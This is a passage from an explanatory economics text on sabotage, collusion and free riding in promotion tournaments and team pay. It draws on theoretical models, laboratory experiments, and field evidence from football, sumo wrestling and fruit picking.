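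In Chen's model, the most capable people may not have the best chance of promotion, whereas Münster finds that attacks by the other contestants narrow a lead but don't reverse it. The results differ because each attack in Münster's model takes a separate amount off the victim's output, while in Chen's the effect of one attack depends on how many others the victim is already facing. Chen also allows some people to be especially good at sabotage, and promoting the best saboteur may be a mistake for the firm.

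The most able people may not want to compete if they win no more often than anyone else. Suppose that each level of effort costs Zhao half as much as it costs Lin, and that costs rise with the square of effort, as in the worked example. Zhao then puts in twice as much effort and bears twice the total cost, but is sabotaged more and has only the same chance at the prize as Lin. Someone like Zhao is the first to look for another job, and the firm may then be certain to promote one of its weakest people because nobody better took part.

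This result depends on how steeply costs rise. If they rise steeply enough, ability reduces people's costs by more than it adds to them, and the ablest do best after all. The employer can also keep able people in the contest with a fixed payment for taking part, but it has to overpay the others, who receive the payment too.

### Why it can pay to hang back

When a contest lasts for some time, able people can also stay in it and hide how good they are. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) models this with three contestants who start level and play two rounds. In each round, a contestant can take one step forward at no cost and can pay a small amount to push one rival back a step. The contestants see one another's positions after the first round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins, and chance decides a tie.

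Suppose only Lin steps forward in the first round. In the second round all three step forward, and Zhao and Mei both push her back. She finishes a step behind them and is certain to lose. If she had stayed where she was in the first round, she would have had a one in three chance of winning. In this equilibrium nobody works in the first round, even though the work is no burden.

The same game has another equilibrium in which everyone works from the start. It requires contestants to treat a leader less harshly in the second round, and Gürtler and Münster consider it less plausible because the leader is the obvious target. The first result also depends on rivals being able to catch up. A contestant who is three steps ahead after the first round can't be caught, so nobody sabotages them.

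### When the weak are the target

The two-round game also has an exception to the rule that rivals attack the strongest. Suppose that Mei starts one step behind Lin and Zhao. If she is still one step behind when the last round begins, Lin and Zhao push each other back, so she wins half the time and they each win a quarter of the time. If she is two steps behind, she has no chance, and Lin and Zhao each win half the time. They therefore have reason to attack her in the first round, and in Gürtler and Münster's equilibrium, each of them does so more often than not.

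Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey includes two more exceptions. When teams compete, the best target may be the other side's weakest member. This happens when each member's effort has diminishing returns and the members' contributions depend on one another, because a little more or less work from the weakest member then changes the team's result the most. In a knockout contest, the most able player may be the one who interferes, by helping the weaker player in the other semi-final in order to face an easier opponent in the final.

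The way prizes are divided can also change which rival is most worth sabotaging. Suppose the store gives the same bonus to the top two of its three salespeople and nothing to the last. Lin now needs to avoid coming last, and Mei is the person she is most likely to beat. Taking 0.1 off Mei's output reduces Lin's risk of finishing last by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the same damage to Zhao.

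*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) analyses sabotage among three contestants of differing ability. With suitable prizes for first and second place, the two stronger contestants attack only the weakest, the weakest attacks only the middle one, and nobody attacks the ablest. The ranking reflects ability much better than in a winner-take-all contest, where attacks on the favourite tend to even out the chances of winning. This holds only for certain combinations of prizes and luck, and only if contestants find effort and sabotage burdensome enough.

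Chowdhury and Gürtler add that such prizes make able people more willing to enter and give contestants a reason to work hard early on, because falling behind is now dangerous. But sabotage continues, and it falls on the person least able to win. Spreading the prizes also reduces effort when extreme luck is rare. An employer who mainly wants to find the best person may accept that, while one who mainly wants output may do better with a smaller prize for the winner.

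## How much sabotage do experiments and field data show?

In theory, people competing for a bigger prize do each other more harm. This is hard to check in real workplaces because saboteurs try to hide what they do, and a colleague who fails to mention something may have forgotten. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers can record every harmful act.

### Bigger prizes and more damage

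*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports the experiment closest to the worked example. In it, 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt played in groups of four for 30 rounds. One student in each group acted as the employer and chose the pay scheme. The other three each chose an effort number from 0 to 100 and a sabotage number from 0 to 50, and paid for both out of their earnings. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit. Sabotage cost three and a half times as much as the same amount of effort, close to the $k = 4$ of the worked example.

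The employer could offer a fixed wage or a tournament with one winner and a prize spread of up to 192 Talers, the experiment's currency. Effort and sabotage both rose with the spread, but less than theory predicts. An extra 100 Talers raised effort by about 11 units, compared with a predicted 29, and sabotage by about 4, compared with a predicted 8. Effort fell further short of its prediction than sabotage did, so output rose by 3 units instead of the predicted 12.5.

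The experiment also tested whether the wording of the instructions and the chance to talk made a difference. In the basic version, the instructions called the two choices "A" and "B". Another version spoke of employers, employees and "sabotage", and a third let all four members of a group, including the employer, send one another text messages. The averages per worker were:

| Version | Pay | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
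|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Fixed wage | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Neutral wording | Tournament | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Choice called "sabotage" | Fixed wage | 22.2 | 2.3 | 17.6 |
| Choice called "sabotage" | Tournament | 39.4 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| Group chat | Fixed wage | 35.5 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| Group chat | Tournament | 46.8 | 8.2 | 30.4 |

With neutral wording, workers put in 13 more units of effort in a tournament than on a fixed wage. But each lost 22 units to sabotage by their two rivals, compared with about 11 on a fixed wage, so output was only 2.4 units higher. These comparisons are imperfect because the employers chose the pay scheme and may have based that choice on how their group behaved in earlier rounds.

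The sabotage under fixed wages is odd, since it cost money and earned nothing. Some of it may have been carelessness or curiosity, which could only raise the amount because no one could choose less than zero. Rivalry may also have played a part, because everyone saw each worker's output after every round. Calling the choice "sabotage" seems to deter people more when they have nothing to gain from it. The label reduced sabotage from 5.7 to 2.3 under fixed wages. In tournaments, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

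Sabotage didn't fall either when the employer doubled the total wage bill and kept the pay spread the same, though effort rose by about 9 units. Harbring and Irlenbusch explain that workers can repay the employer's kindness by working harder or by sabotaging less, but working harder improves their chance of winning, while sabotaging less reduces it.

Chat had a much larger effect. Average sabotage across all pay schemes fell from 9.5 to 4.4, largely because groups agreed on a high fixed wage in return for hard work. Employers chose fixed wages 60% of the time with chat, compared with 29% without it. These agreements depended on having another round to come, and in the last round chat no longer raised effort or reduced sabotage.

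Employers in these experiments adjusted to the risk of sabotage. They offered tournaments about 85% of the time when workers could choose only effort, compared with 59% when sabotage was possible. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result from Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008), whose experiment had two workers and a harsher form of sabotage. Each worker could either leave the other alone or destroy all of the other's output. Sabotage was less common when the prize spread was small. Without guidance from Lazear's theory, the students acting as employers chose smaller spreads when sabotage was possible, which is the best response in that theory.

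### When colleagues count each other's work

Office workers can often sabotage a rival just by making the rival look worse, which experiments that ask people to choose a sabotage number capture poorly. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied this with real work in *Tournaments and Office Politics*. The 160 participants, all students, worked in sessions of eight, spending 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the other workers' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope per box from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count and rate the envelopes, so they could compare the students' reports with those of someone who had nothing to gain.

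Under the piece rate, workers earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the worker with the highest adjusted output got another $25, about twice what the average worker earned from the envelopes. One tournament used only the supervisor's figures. The other used the average of reports from the supervisor and the seven rivals, so workers could improve their chances by marking the others down.

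| Pay scheme | Envelopes made | Adjusted output, letter carrier | Adjusted output, other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor's figures | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' reports included | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When rivals' reports counted, rivals credited a worker with about two fewer adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did, or a fifth of the total. Fewer than half of their counts matched the letter carrier's, compared with nearly 80% under the piece rate. Still, people were far more honest than they would have been if they were purely self-interested. Only 9 of roughly 280 reports gave everyone else zero, although doing so carried no penalty and offered the best chance of winning.

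The loss of work cost the employer more than the false reports did. Workers made about 2.5 fewer envelopes than in the tournament that used the supervisor's figures, and also fewer than under the piece rate. The worked example doesn't predict this drop, because sabotage there takes the same amount off a rival's output however hard the rival works, and so doesn't change the incentive to work. In the envelope experiment, workers mainly undercounted the output of rivals who had outproduced them. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a lead of four envelopes shrank to three in a rival's report, which reduced the reward for getting ahead.

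Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people worked less because they expected to be cheated. In this tournament, only 60% of workers said they had expected honest reports from the others, compared with 88% of all participants. After adjusting for this answer, the study found that output was no lower than under the piece rate. This explanation is less certain than the drop in output itself, because workers answered the question at the end of the session, after they had counted one another's envelopes. Someone who had just marked down seven rivals might well claim to have expected the same from them.

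People also marked each other down when they had nothing to gain. In the tournament that used only the supervisor's figures, workers still credited their rivals with almost one adjusted envelope fewer than the letter carrier did. Under the piece rate they were, if anything, slightly generous. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that nearly half of the under-reporting in the other tournament may have been this kind of emotional reaction to competition, and the rest strategy. That split is rough because it assumes that the two effects add up, and the difference of almost one envelope is only borderline significant.

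### Rivalry on a flat wage

A flat wage may not prevent sabotage if people harm their rivals even when they earn nothing by it. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, studied this with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. They worked in groups of three, with new partners in each of ten periods. In each period, they had two minutes to decode numbers into letters, a tedious task, and received €1 however much they did. They could stop at any time and read a magazine.

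Participants who saw only their own score averaged 23.2 solved problems per period. Others saw all three scores at the end of each period, and their later partners could see how often they had come first or last. These participants averaged 28.8, about a quarter more, and almost nobody sat a period out. Pride in one's rank, or dread of coming last, raised output without any extra pay.

In another version, participants could pay to lower a partner's score after seeing the initial ranking. Each point removed cost the saboteur 5 cents. The victim's pay didn't change, and the victim didn't find out who was responsible. In a typical period, 7% of participants paid to do this, but 35% did so at least once in the ten periods. When the screen also showed a gold medal for the top worker and a donkey hat for the bottom one, the figures rose to 14% and 51%. Saboteurs spent a fifth to a quarter of that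 period's wage on it.

Without the medals and hats, sabotage destroyed only about 0.4 problems per participant per period, less than 2% of output. As in the envelope experiment, the possibility of sabotage did more harm than the acts themselves. Participants solved 25.5 problems before any sabotage took place, compared with 28.8 when there was a ranking but no sabotage. This lost effort was about eight times as large as the direct damage and cancelled more than half of the gain from showing people their rank.

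People who had been sabotaged worked less in the next period. People who never sabotaged anyone also had lower scores, even in periods when nobody sabotaged them. Charness and colleagues see this as a sign that a hostile atmosphere demotivates people. Another possible explanation is that people who care more about rank both work harder and sabotage more.

Every participant who could sabotage also saw a ranking, so the experiment has no direct comparison with sabotage under flat pay without a ranking. The best evidence that rank was the motive is the choice of victims. Participants mostly targeted the person just above them or someone with the same score, whereas people who simply enjoyed doing harm would have had no reason to be so selective. Victims also sabotaged more in the next period even though their partners had changed, so some of the sabotage was blind revenge.

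Social ties changed how participants competed. When everyone in a group came from the same school, members sabotaged one another less. But in a separate version of the experiment, where participants could pay to inflate their own scores, members of such groups inflated theirs more. They still wanted to win, but preferred not to hurt a schoolmate.

Experiments like this one can exaggerate sabotage, because participants who are given a way to harm others may assume that the researchers want it used. Charness and colleagues reply that a wish to please the experimenter could not explain all the differences between the versions. The envelope experiment is less open to this objection, because nobody offered the workers sabotage as an option and they had to disguise it as an honest count. Laboratory experiments can also understate sabotage, since the stakes are a few euros and the participants are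 strangers who will soon go home.

So if the store pays Lin and Zhao a flat wage but posts their monthly sales on the staff-room wall, they lose the financial reason to hide the testers but may still do so out of pride. The store may still prefer this to a bonus, which would add a financial motive.

### Sabotage in sport

Most of the field evidence comes from sport, because referees and statisticians record what competitors do to each other. To encourage attacking play, football's authorities raised the prize for a win from two points to three and left a draw at one. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in a 2005 paper also called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, used this change to study Spanish teams. They compared the teams' play in the league with the same teams' play in a competition where the rewards had not changed, which helps to separate the effect of the new rule from other changes in the game.

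The study counted forwards and shots on goal as effort, and defenders and yellow cards as sabotage. Teams attacked more after the change, but they also committed substantially more sabotage, and they scored no more goals than before. Teams that were ahead became more cautious. This fits the theory well, since the bigger prize encouraged both effort and sabotage, and the extra sabotage cancelled out the extra effort.

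These measures are debatable, because adding a defender is a normal and legal way to stop the other side scoring, and the number of yellow cards also depends on the referee. But if goals are the output, defending reduces a rival's output in order to win, which is close to the economic definition of sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch add that football is a contest between teams, so the results may apply less directly to individuals competing for a bonus.

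Favourites and underdogs also seem to play differently. In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues examined 765 matches in the top German league between 2005 and 2008. They used betting odds to measure how unequal the teams were and treated successful tackles as constructive effort. Favourites made a larger share of these tackles, and underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls. In the worked example, a weaker contestant has no more reason to sabotage than a stronger one, because doing more of either effort or sabotage doesn't make the other harder. The German pattern makes more sense if players have to divide their energy between the two, as in Chen's model, and the underdog's honest effort achieves less. But successful tackles also depend on skill, and a weaker side may foul more only because its players arrive late to the ball.

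In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler cite other field studies of sport as evidence that contestants sabotage one another. For example, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) studied judo contests after a rule change removed the penalty for a first offence.

It is less clear how far the football results apply to an office. A player fouls in public and faces a known penalty, while Lin can hide a tester when nobody is looking and deny it afterwards. The results make it more believable that bigger prizes increase sabotage at work, but they don't show how much of it there is.

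### Sabotage and withheld help at work

Chowdhury and Gürtler wrote in 2015 that there were almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport, because hardly anyone keeps records of it. Surveys give some idea of how often people mistreat colleagues. Charness and colleagues cite a French government survey of nearly 50,000 workers, in which 17% said they had been victims of unethical behaviour at work. In a Workplace Bullying Institute survey of 4,210 people, 35% reported repeated mistreatment. Both figures include sabotage along with other behaviour, such as intimidation, and neither shows whether competition for rewards was the cause.

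Individual cases also show that serious sabotage happens. In the 1990s, workers at the American computer company Digital Equipment copied colleagues' computer files and claimed the work as their own. In another case, a postdoctoral researcher destroyed a colleague's experiments to get ahead. However, people are more likely to retell the most dramatic cases.

Researchers can ask people about help more easily than about sabotage. Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian work groups found less helping and more individual effort where promotion incentives were strong, as tournament theory predicts. The survey asked workers how willing others in their group were to help, so they didn't have to admit to anything themselves. Even so, Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that a firm's culture or personal sympathies may have influenced the answers. Ambitious people may also seek out firms where promotion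 is worth a lot, in which case the difference would partly reflect who works there.

A group that has only stopped helping would give the same answers to this survey as one that has started doing harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler therefore go a little too far when they treat the survey as evidence that sabotage matters in practice, on the grounds that help is the opposite of sabotage.

People may have a financial reason to withhold help even without a tournament. Brown and Heywood (2009), in *Helpless in finance*, surveyed finance employees whose pay depended on their individual performance. Those who said they did not help their co-workers earned significantly more, especially if their pay depended strongly on performance. Employees whose co-workers helped them also earned more. The theory of piece rates predicts both findings, but the survey can't rule out that the highest earners had jobs with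 less opportunity to help.

Forced ranking is a more direct form of office tournament, in which managers have to place some employees at the top and some at the bottom, even if everyone has done well. Harbring and Irlenbusch cite a 1999 estimate that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies judged employees partly by comparing them with one another, for example through forced rankings.

The best-known example is Microsoft, where employees competed for rank under the review system that Steve Ballmer introduced as chief executive. Top-ranked employees received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. Chowdhury and Gürtler quote a Microsoft engineer who said that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's efforts."

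This testimony is useful because it comes from inside a company and describes behaviour that outsiders rarely see. It shows that at least some employees thought the ranking set them against their colleagues, and the reports of withheld information match what the theory predicts. But a few accounts can't show how common such behaviour was or how much work was lost because of it. Employees who did badly in the reviews also had a reason to blame their rivals.

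The testimony also can't show that the ranking caused the sabotage. Engineers at a large company compete for promotions and influence over the product under almost any review system, and some would withhold information even without the ranking. Some accounts also attribute part of Microsoft's decline after 2000 to the system, which is harder still to establish because the company's fortunes also depended on its products and competitors. A company could provide better evidence by dropping the ranking in some teams, keeping it in others, and comparing how often people in each group shared information and how much they produced.

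## When do contestants agree not to compete?

Lin and Zhao can also stop competing for the bonus. The store pays one winner's prize and one loser's prize every month, however much the two of them sell. If both ease off by the same amount, each keeps an even chance of the bonus and has an easier month. Dye raised this problem in 1984, in one of the papers that first modelled sabotage, and Zhijun Chen (2005), in *Divide and Conquer*, credits Mookherjee with pointing it out in the same year. (This is not the Chen whose model of promotion contests came up earlier.)

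Workers on a piece rate can't gain by agreeing to work less. If Lin and Zhao earned the full value of their output and both cut their effort from 1 to 0, each would avoid effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay but lose 1 in pay. Under team pay, they would gain by agreeing to work harder, which the employer would welcome.

Zhijun Chen notes that a tournament's fixed prize fund makes an employer's promises credible when nobody can prove to an outsider how well the employees did. An employer who promised a commission could pay less by claiming that results were poor, but one who promised a bonus to the better of two people has to pay it to one of them anyway, so lying saves nothing. But the fixed fund also means that the employees lose no pay when they all do badly.

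### What the pact is worth

At the best spread in the worked example, 1.2, each worker chooses an effort level of 0.6 and a sabotage level of 0.15, which together cost her 0.225 a round. If both do nothing, each saves that cost and still wins half the time.

Suppose the store sets the prizes so that it breaks even when the two workers compete. The average prize is then 0.45, and each keeps 0.225 after her costs. The pact doubles this to 0.45. The store pays the same prizes for no output, so it loses 0.45 per worker, twice what each worker gains.

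A store would notice if two salespeople sold nothing, but it might miss it if both eased off a little, because their sales would fall together as they would in a bad season. Employers who pay by rank because such shocks affect all their workers are therefore the least able to detect this kind of collusion.

### Why would either of them keep to it?

If Zhao does nothing, Lin's best reply is effort of 0.44 and sabotage of 0.11. Her chance of winning rises to 74%, and she gains about 0.164 after costs. If they compete only once, Zhao can work this out too, and the pact fails.

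In a contest that repeats every month, Zhao can threaten to compete in every later round if Lin cheats once. Let $\delta$ be the weight that Lin gives to the next round compared with the present one. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$0.164 \le 0.225\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = 0.225\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is about 0.42 or more. The weight depends on how patient Lin is and on how likely the contest is to continue. With a monthly bonus, patience hardly matters, so she only has to think there is at least a 42% chance that the two will still be competing next month. Most colleagues would pass that test easily. If both know which month will be the last, however, neither has anything to lose in it, so both will compete then. That removes the threat in the month before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier month.

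A bigger prize doesn't break the pact. With a spread of 2, Lin gains 0.385 by cheating, but competing lowers each worker's payoff by 0.625 a round, so the pact holds at a weight of 0.38 on future rounds.

The threat is much weaker if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose Lin and Zhao see each other's sales but not each other's effort. Someone who makes no effort can sell at most 1, by luck, so only sales above 1 prove effort. If Lin secretly puts in a small effort $x$, her expected prize rises by $0.6x$ and her chance of exposure is $x/2$. To deter her, exposure must make her lose at least 1.2 in later rounds, which requires a weight of about 0.84.

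Splitting the bonus makes secret effort less of a problem. If the winner always gives the loser half the spread, neither contestant gains by working. The winner is tempted to keep the 0.6 she owes, but the loser will notice. This pact holds at a weight of 0.73.

In Zhijun Chen's model the contestants also split the prize, but an outsider enforces the agreement, so it holds even in a single round. In his example, two clerks in a government department compete for promotion. The head of a rival office is happy to enforce their agreement because it makes the clerks' boss look bad.

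Contestants may be able to avoid competing without a threat or a contract if the scheme has more than one equilibrium. Mookherjee's paper considered the problem that workers may settle on an outcome the employer didn't intend. In Zhijun Chen's simple model, each of two workers either works or shirks, work makes a good result more likely, and a coin toss decides ties. The smallest prize that gets both to work leaves each of them indifferent between working and shirking. Because working adds the same amount to a worker's chance of winning whatever the colleague does, both shirking is also an equilibrium. Both workers prefer it because they have the same chance at the prize without the effort. A slightly larger prize solves the problem here, as long as the workers can't make a binding agreement.

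### A pact the employer would welcome

Suppose Lin and Zhao agree to stop sabotaging each other but keep their selling effort at 0.6. Each worker's output rises from 0.45 to 0.6, and each saves the 0.045 she was spending on sabotage. The surplus rises from 0.225 to 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a piece rate would produce.

This pact is slightly harder to keep than the agreement to do nothing. It needs a weight of about 0.49 if each worker can see what the other does. It also saves each worker only 0.045 a round, compared with 0.225 for doing nothing. Two colleagues who trust each other enough to make either pact will probably agree to do nothing, which hurts the store, unless they care about the store or fear getting caught.

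In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, contestants who had a group chat worked harder and sabotaged each other less than those without one, as they would under a pact that helps the employer. But the student acting as employer could read the chat, so contestants couldn't use it to plan a slowdown in secret. If they had been able to talk privately, they might have agreed to work less.

### Fruit pickers who held back

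The best-known evidence that workers hold back under relative pay comes from a fruit farm studied in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005). The farm first paid pickers according to how their output compared with the group average, then switched to piece rates. The first scheme had no single prize, but each worker's effort still lowered the others' pay.

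Suppose each of ten pickers earns a fixed sum multiplied by her own output and divided by the group's average. If one picks 10% more than the rest, the average rises by 1%. Her pay goes up by about 9%, and each of the other nine loses about 1%, so her gain equals their combined loss. The total wage bill stays the same however much fruit the group picks, so everyone would be better off if they all slowed down.

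A purely selfish picker would ignore this. Her own output barely changes the average in a large group, so she has almost as much reason to work as under a piece rate that pays the same per kilo. But on the farm, the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates than under relative pay.

Bandiera and colleagues explain the gap by showing that workers took some account of the harm their effort did to others, especially when they worked alongside friends. Under piece rates, working beside friends made no difference to a worker's pace, so chatting is unlikely to explain why friends picked slowly under relative pay. The weather or the crop could have changed between the two pay schemes, which were used at different times, but that wouldn't explain why friendship mattered only under relative pay.

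The pickers held back only when they and the others could see each other, which Bandiera and colleagues take as ruling out pure altruism. Someone who holds back because she cares about her friend's wages should do so whether or not anyone is watching. The pickers may have been afraid of what the others would do if they didn't hold back.

Fear of retaliation fits this pattern well. As in the example with Lin and Zhao, a pact is much easier to keep when each side can see how hard the other works. Friends can also punish each other in ways that strangers can't, such as ending the friendship. But the pattern would be the same if pickers were willing to go slowly only while they saw their neighbours doing so, or if they didn't want to look greedy. The study therefore gives good evidence that the restraint depended on pickers being able to see each other, but it is less clear what they thought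 would happen if they sped up.

### Trading wins in sumo

Contestants can also collude by selling a victory to whoever needs it most. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) looked for this among Japan's elite sumo wrestlers. A wrestler fights 15 bouts in each tournament, and his record moves him up or down the official ranking, which determines his salary and privileges. Most wins are worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11 because it turns a losing record into a winning one.

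Duggan and Levitt roughly estimate that one place in the sumo rankings is worth about $3,000 a year. At that rate, a wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 a year at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins has about $9,000. Both can gain if the opponent loses on purpose and gets something in return.

Duggan and Levitt used records of more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. When only one of the two wrestlers needed a win on the last day to reach eight, he won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If fixing explains the whole excess, half of those bouts were fixed.

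Wrestlers who need a win may simply try harder, so the important evidence comes from later bouts. The next time the same two met, the wrestler who had needed the win did about 7 points worse than expected. This drop occurred after bouts he had won, but when he had lost the crucial bout, his later results against that opponent were no worse than before. By their second meeting after the crucial bout, results had returned to normal. Extra effort on the last day wouldn't cause this pattern, but it makes sense if the opponent had agreed to lose in return for a win next time.

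The returned favours account for only about two thirds of the extra wins. Duggan and Levitt think this is too little to be all that the losing side receives. They mention rumours of cash payments but have no evidence for them.

Match-fixing also seems to have stopped under media scrutiny. In the three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of it, wrestlers who needed a win did no better than usual. Three tournaments are a small sample, but insiders' accusations also suggest that bouts were fixed. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two wrestlers named as corrupt met, the one who needed the win won 26 percentage points more often than he otherwise would have against that opponent. Bouts involving a wrestler named as honest showed no clear effect. The accusers may have relied partly on the same suspicious results, so their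 lists aren't fully independent evidence.

The data give less support to the idea that frequent meetings sustain collusion. Wrestlers who had met more often in the past year were no more likely to trade wins. Those in their last year did slightly worse when they needed a win, as the theory predicts, but the difference could be due to chance. The deals may have depended less on the two individuals than on their stables, the training groups in which wrestlers live. If wrestlers from one stable did unusually well when they needed a win against another stable, wrestlers from the second stable also tended to do unusually well when they needed a win against the first. A stable that punishes its members for breaking deals can sustain collusion even if the two wrestlers rarely meet.

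Lin and Zhao value the store's bonus equally and collude to save effort, whereas sumo wrestlers collude because a win is worth more to one of them than to the other. The sport's officials could remove that motive by making the eighth win worth the same as any other. Duggan and Levitt also suggest raising the risk of detection and rewarding people who report fixing.

### How an employer can break a pact

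Treating identical workers differently is a less obvious defence against collusion. *Collusion and discrimination in organizations* (Ishiguro, 2004) studies employees who can promise each other payments but can't tie them directly to how hard each has worked. The best contract that withstands their collusion offers them different pay schemes even if they are equally productive. But according to Zhijun Chen's account of the result, such a contract can get the favoured employee to work only while the other shirks, so the employer can't get the efficient level of effort from both.

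Zhijun Chen argues that favouritism is better at preventing these pacts if the employer keeps it secret. Suppose the store plans to give one of the two the bonus more often when both have done well. If everyone knows that Zhao is the favourite, she will want a bigger share of the money in return for not competing hard. Lin can agree to that, so the pact survives.

Now suppose the store picks the favourite by chance and tells only Lin who it is. Lin will want a bigger share if she is the favourite, but she has a reason to say she is even if she isn't, and Zhao can't check. For Lin to tell the truth, the pact has to reward her for admitting that she is not the favourite, and this uses up some of what the two would gain by colluding. Zhijun Chen shows that the employer may then be able to get both of them to work. His model leaves out how employees would react if they suspected their employer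 had secretly rigged the contest. They may put in less effort or refuse to take part.

An employer can also make side payments harder. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) considers an architect and a builder who work on the same project one after the other. The builder can see from the plans whether the architect has worked hard, so the client could base the architect's pay on the builder's report. But a lazy architect would want to bribe the builder to say nothing. Because neither has any money of his own, they can pay bribes only out of their wages. The client can therefore limit the possible bribes by dividing the same total pay between them differently.

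The client could go further and pay secret wages that are sometimes zero by chance. Someone who owes a bribe can then claim he received nothing, so his promise to pay is worth little. At the store, Lin could win the bonus and tell Zhao that nobody got it that month. However, Baliga and Sjöström doubt that a court could easily enforce random wages. Employees would also have to trust an employer who could save money by falsely claiming that their wage had come out as zero.

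## Why does team pay invite free riding, and what can stop it?

If the store splits the counter's takings equally between Lin and Zhao, neither gains by hiding the testers, and they can't do nothing and share a bonus. But both still have a reason to free ride, because half of what each produces goes to the other.

### What a share of the total is worth

Suppose a team of $n$ workers divides its output equally. As in the worked example, each worker can help one colleague, and each receives help from one colleague. If Lin adds a unit to the team's output, through her own effort or through help, her pay rises by $1/n$. Setting that equal to the marginal cost of effort and of help gives

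$$e = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{4n}, \qquad \text{surplus} = \frac{1.25}{n} - \frac{0.625}{n^2}.$$

| Team size | Effort | Help | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.119 |

Under team pay, a pair reaches about 0.47, which is three quarters of the maximum of 0.625 and slightly less than the 0.5 reached under a piece rate. This assumes that help is four times as costly as effort. If it were less than three times as costly, the pair would do better under team pay than under a piece rate. A team of five does no better than two workers in the best tournament, and a team of ten does about half as well as a team of five.

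### Why no way of dividing the output works

Unequal shares don't stop free riding. If Lin gets 90% of the takings, she works nearly as hard as she should, but Zhao hardly works at all. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output prevents free riding in a model where the employer sees only the team's total output, luck doesn't affect output, and the members together receive exactly what they produce.

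Let $X$ be the total output, $s_i(X)$ the pay of worker $i$ and $c_i(e_i)$ the cost of her effort. At the best level of effort, a little more would cost her exactly what it adds to the total:

$$c_i'(e_i) = \frac{\partial X}{\partial e_i}.$$

But a worker who considers only her own pay stops where

$$c_i'(e_i) = s_i'(X)\,\frac{\partial X}{\partial e_i}.$$

Both equations can hold only if $s_i'(X) = 1$ for every worker, meaning that each worker's pay rises by the full value of any extra output. But when output rises by 1, the team has only 1 more to share, so the slopes $s_i'$ have to add up to 1. With two or more workers, they can't each equal 1.

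This argument covers only rules under which pay varies smoothly with output. Holmström's full proof shows that rules with a jump, such as a heavy fine if the takings miss a target, also fail. Suppose, leaving help aside, that Lin and Zhao both put in the best effort of 1. If one of them eases off enough to lower total output by 0.1, she saves 0.095 in effort. The store can't tell which of them did it, so it has to cut the pay of each by at least 0.095 to deter both. The cuts total at least 0.19, but there is only 0.1 less to share out. The store could fine Lin and give the money to Zhao, but then Zhao would gain by slacking.

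A pay rule with a jump still doesn't prevent free riding when output is partly random, as it is at the store. A worker's average pay then changes smoothly with her effort even if the rule has a jump, so the short argument applies again.

### Bringing in an outsider

The proof depends on the team's total pay always equaling its output. A budget breaker is an outside party who allows the two to differ by adding to the team's pay or keeping part of what it produces.

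Suppose the store's owner pays Lin all of the counter's takings and pays Zhao the same amount. Each of them then earns 1 more for every extra unit of output, whoever produces it. Lin and Zhao therefore both choose the best levels, effort of 1 and help of 0.25, and together produce 2.5 on average. The owner owes them 5, twice what the counter brings in, and recovers the difference by charging each of them a fixed fee of 1.25. Each worker's pay averages 1.25 after the fee, which leaves her the full surplus of 0.625 after her costs. The fee doesn't weaken her reason to work because she owes it whatever she does.

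Holmström argued from this that a firm whose owner stands partly apart from the workforce has an advantage over a partnership whose members divide everything they make. In his account, the owner can run a scheme in which total pay need not equal what the team produces, without having to supervise anyone.

### The outsider's own temptations

In the scheme above, the owner receives 1 for every unit of output and pays out 2, so she saves 1 for each unit the workers fail to produce. In a team of ten, she would save 9. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that the budget breaker can therefore profit by bribing a worker to shirk.

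Suppose the owner privately asks Lin to do nothing. Output falls by 1.25 and the total wage bill by 2.5, so the owner gains 1.25. Lin loses 1.25 in pay but saves 0.625 in effort and help. Any bribe between 0.625 and 1.25 leaves both the owner and Lin better off, while Zhao loses 1.25 despite working as hard as before. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as a reason employers use such schemes less often than active supervision, even though the schemes would save the cost of supervising.

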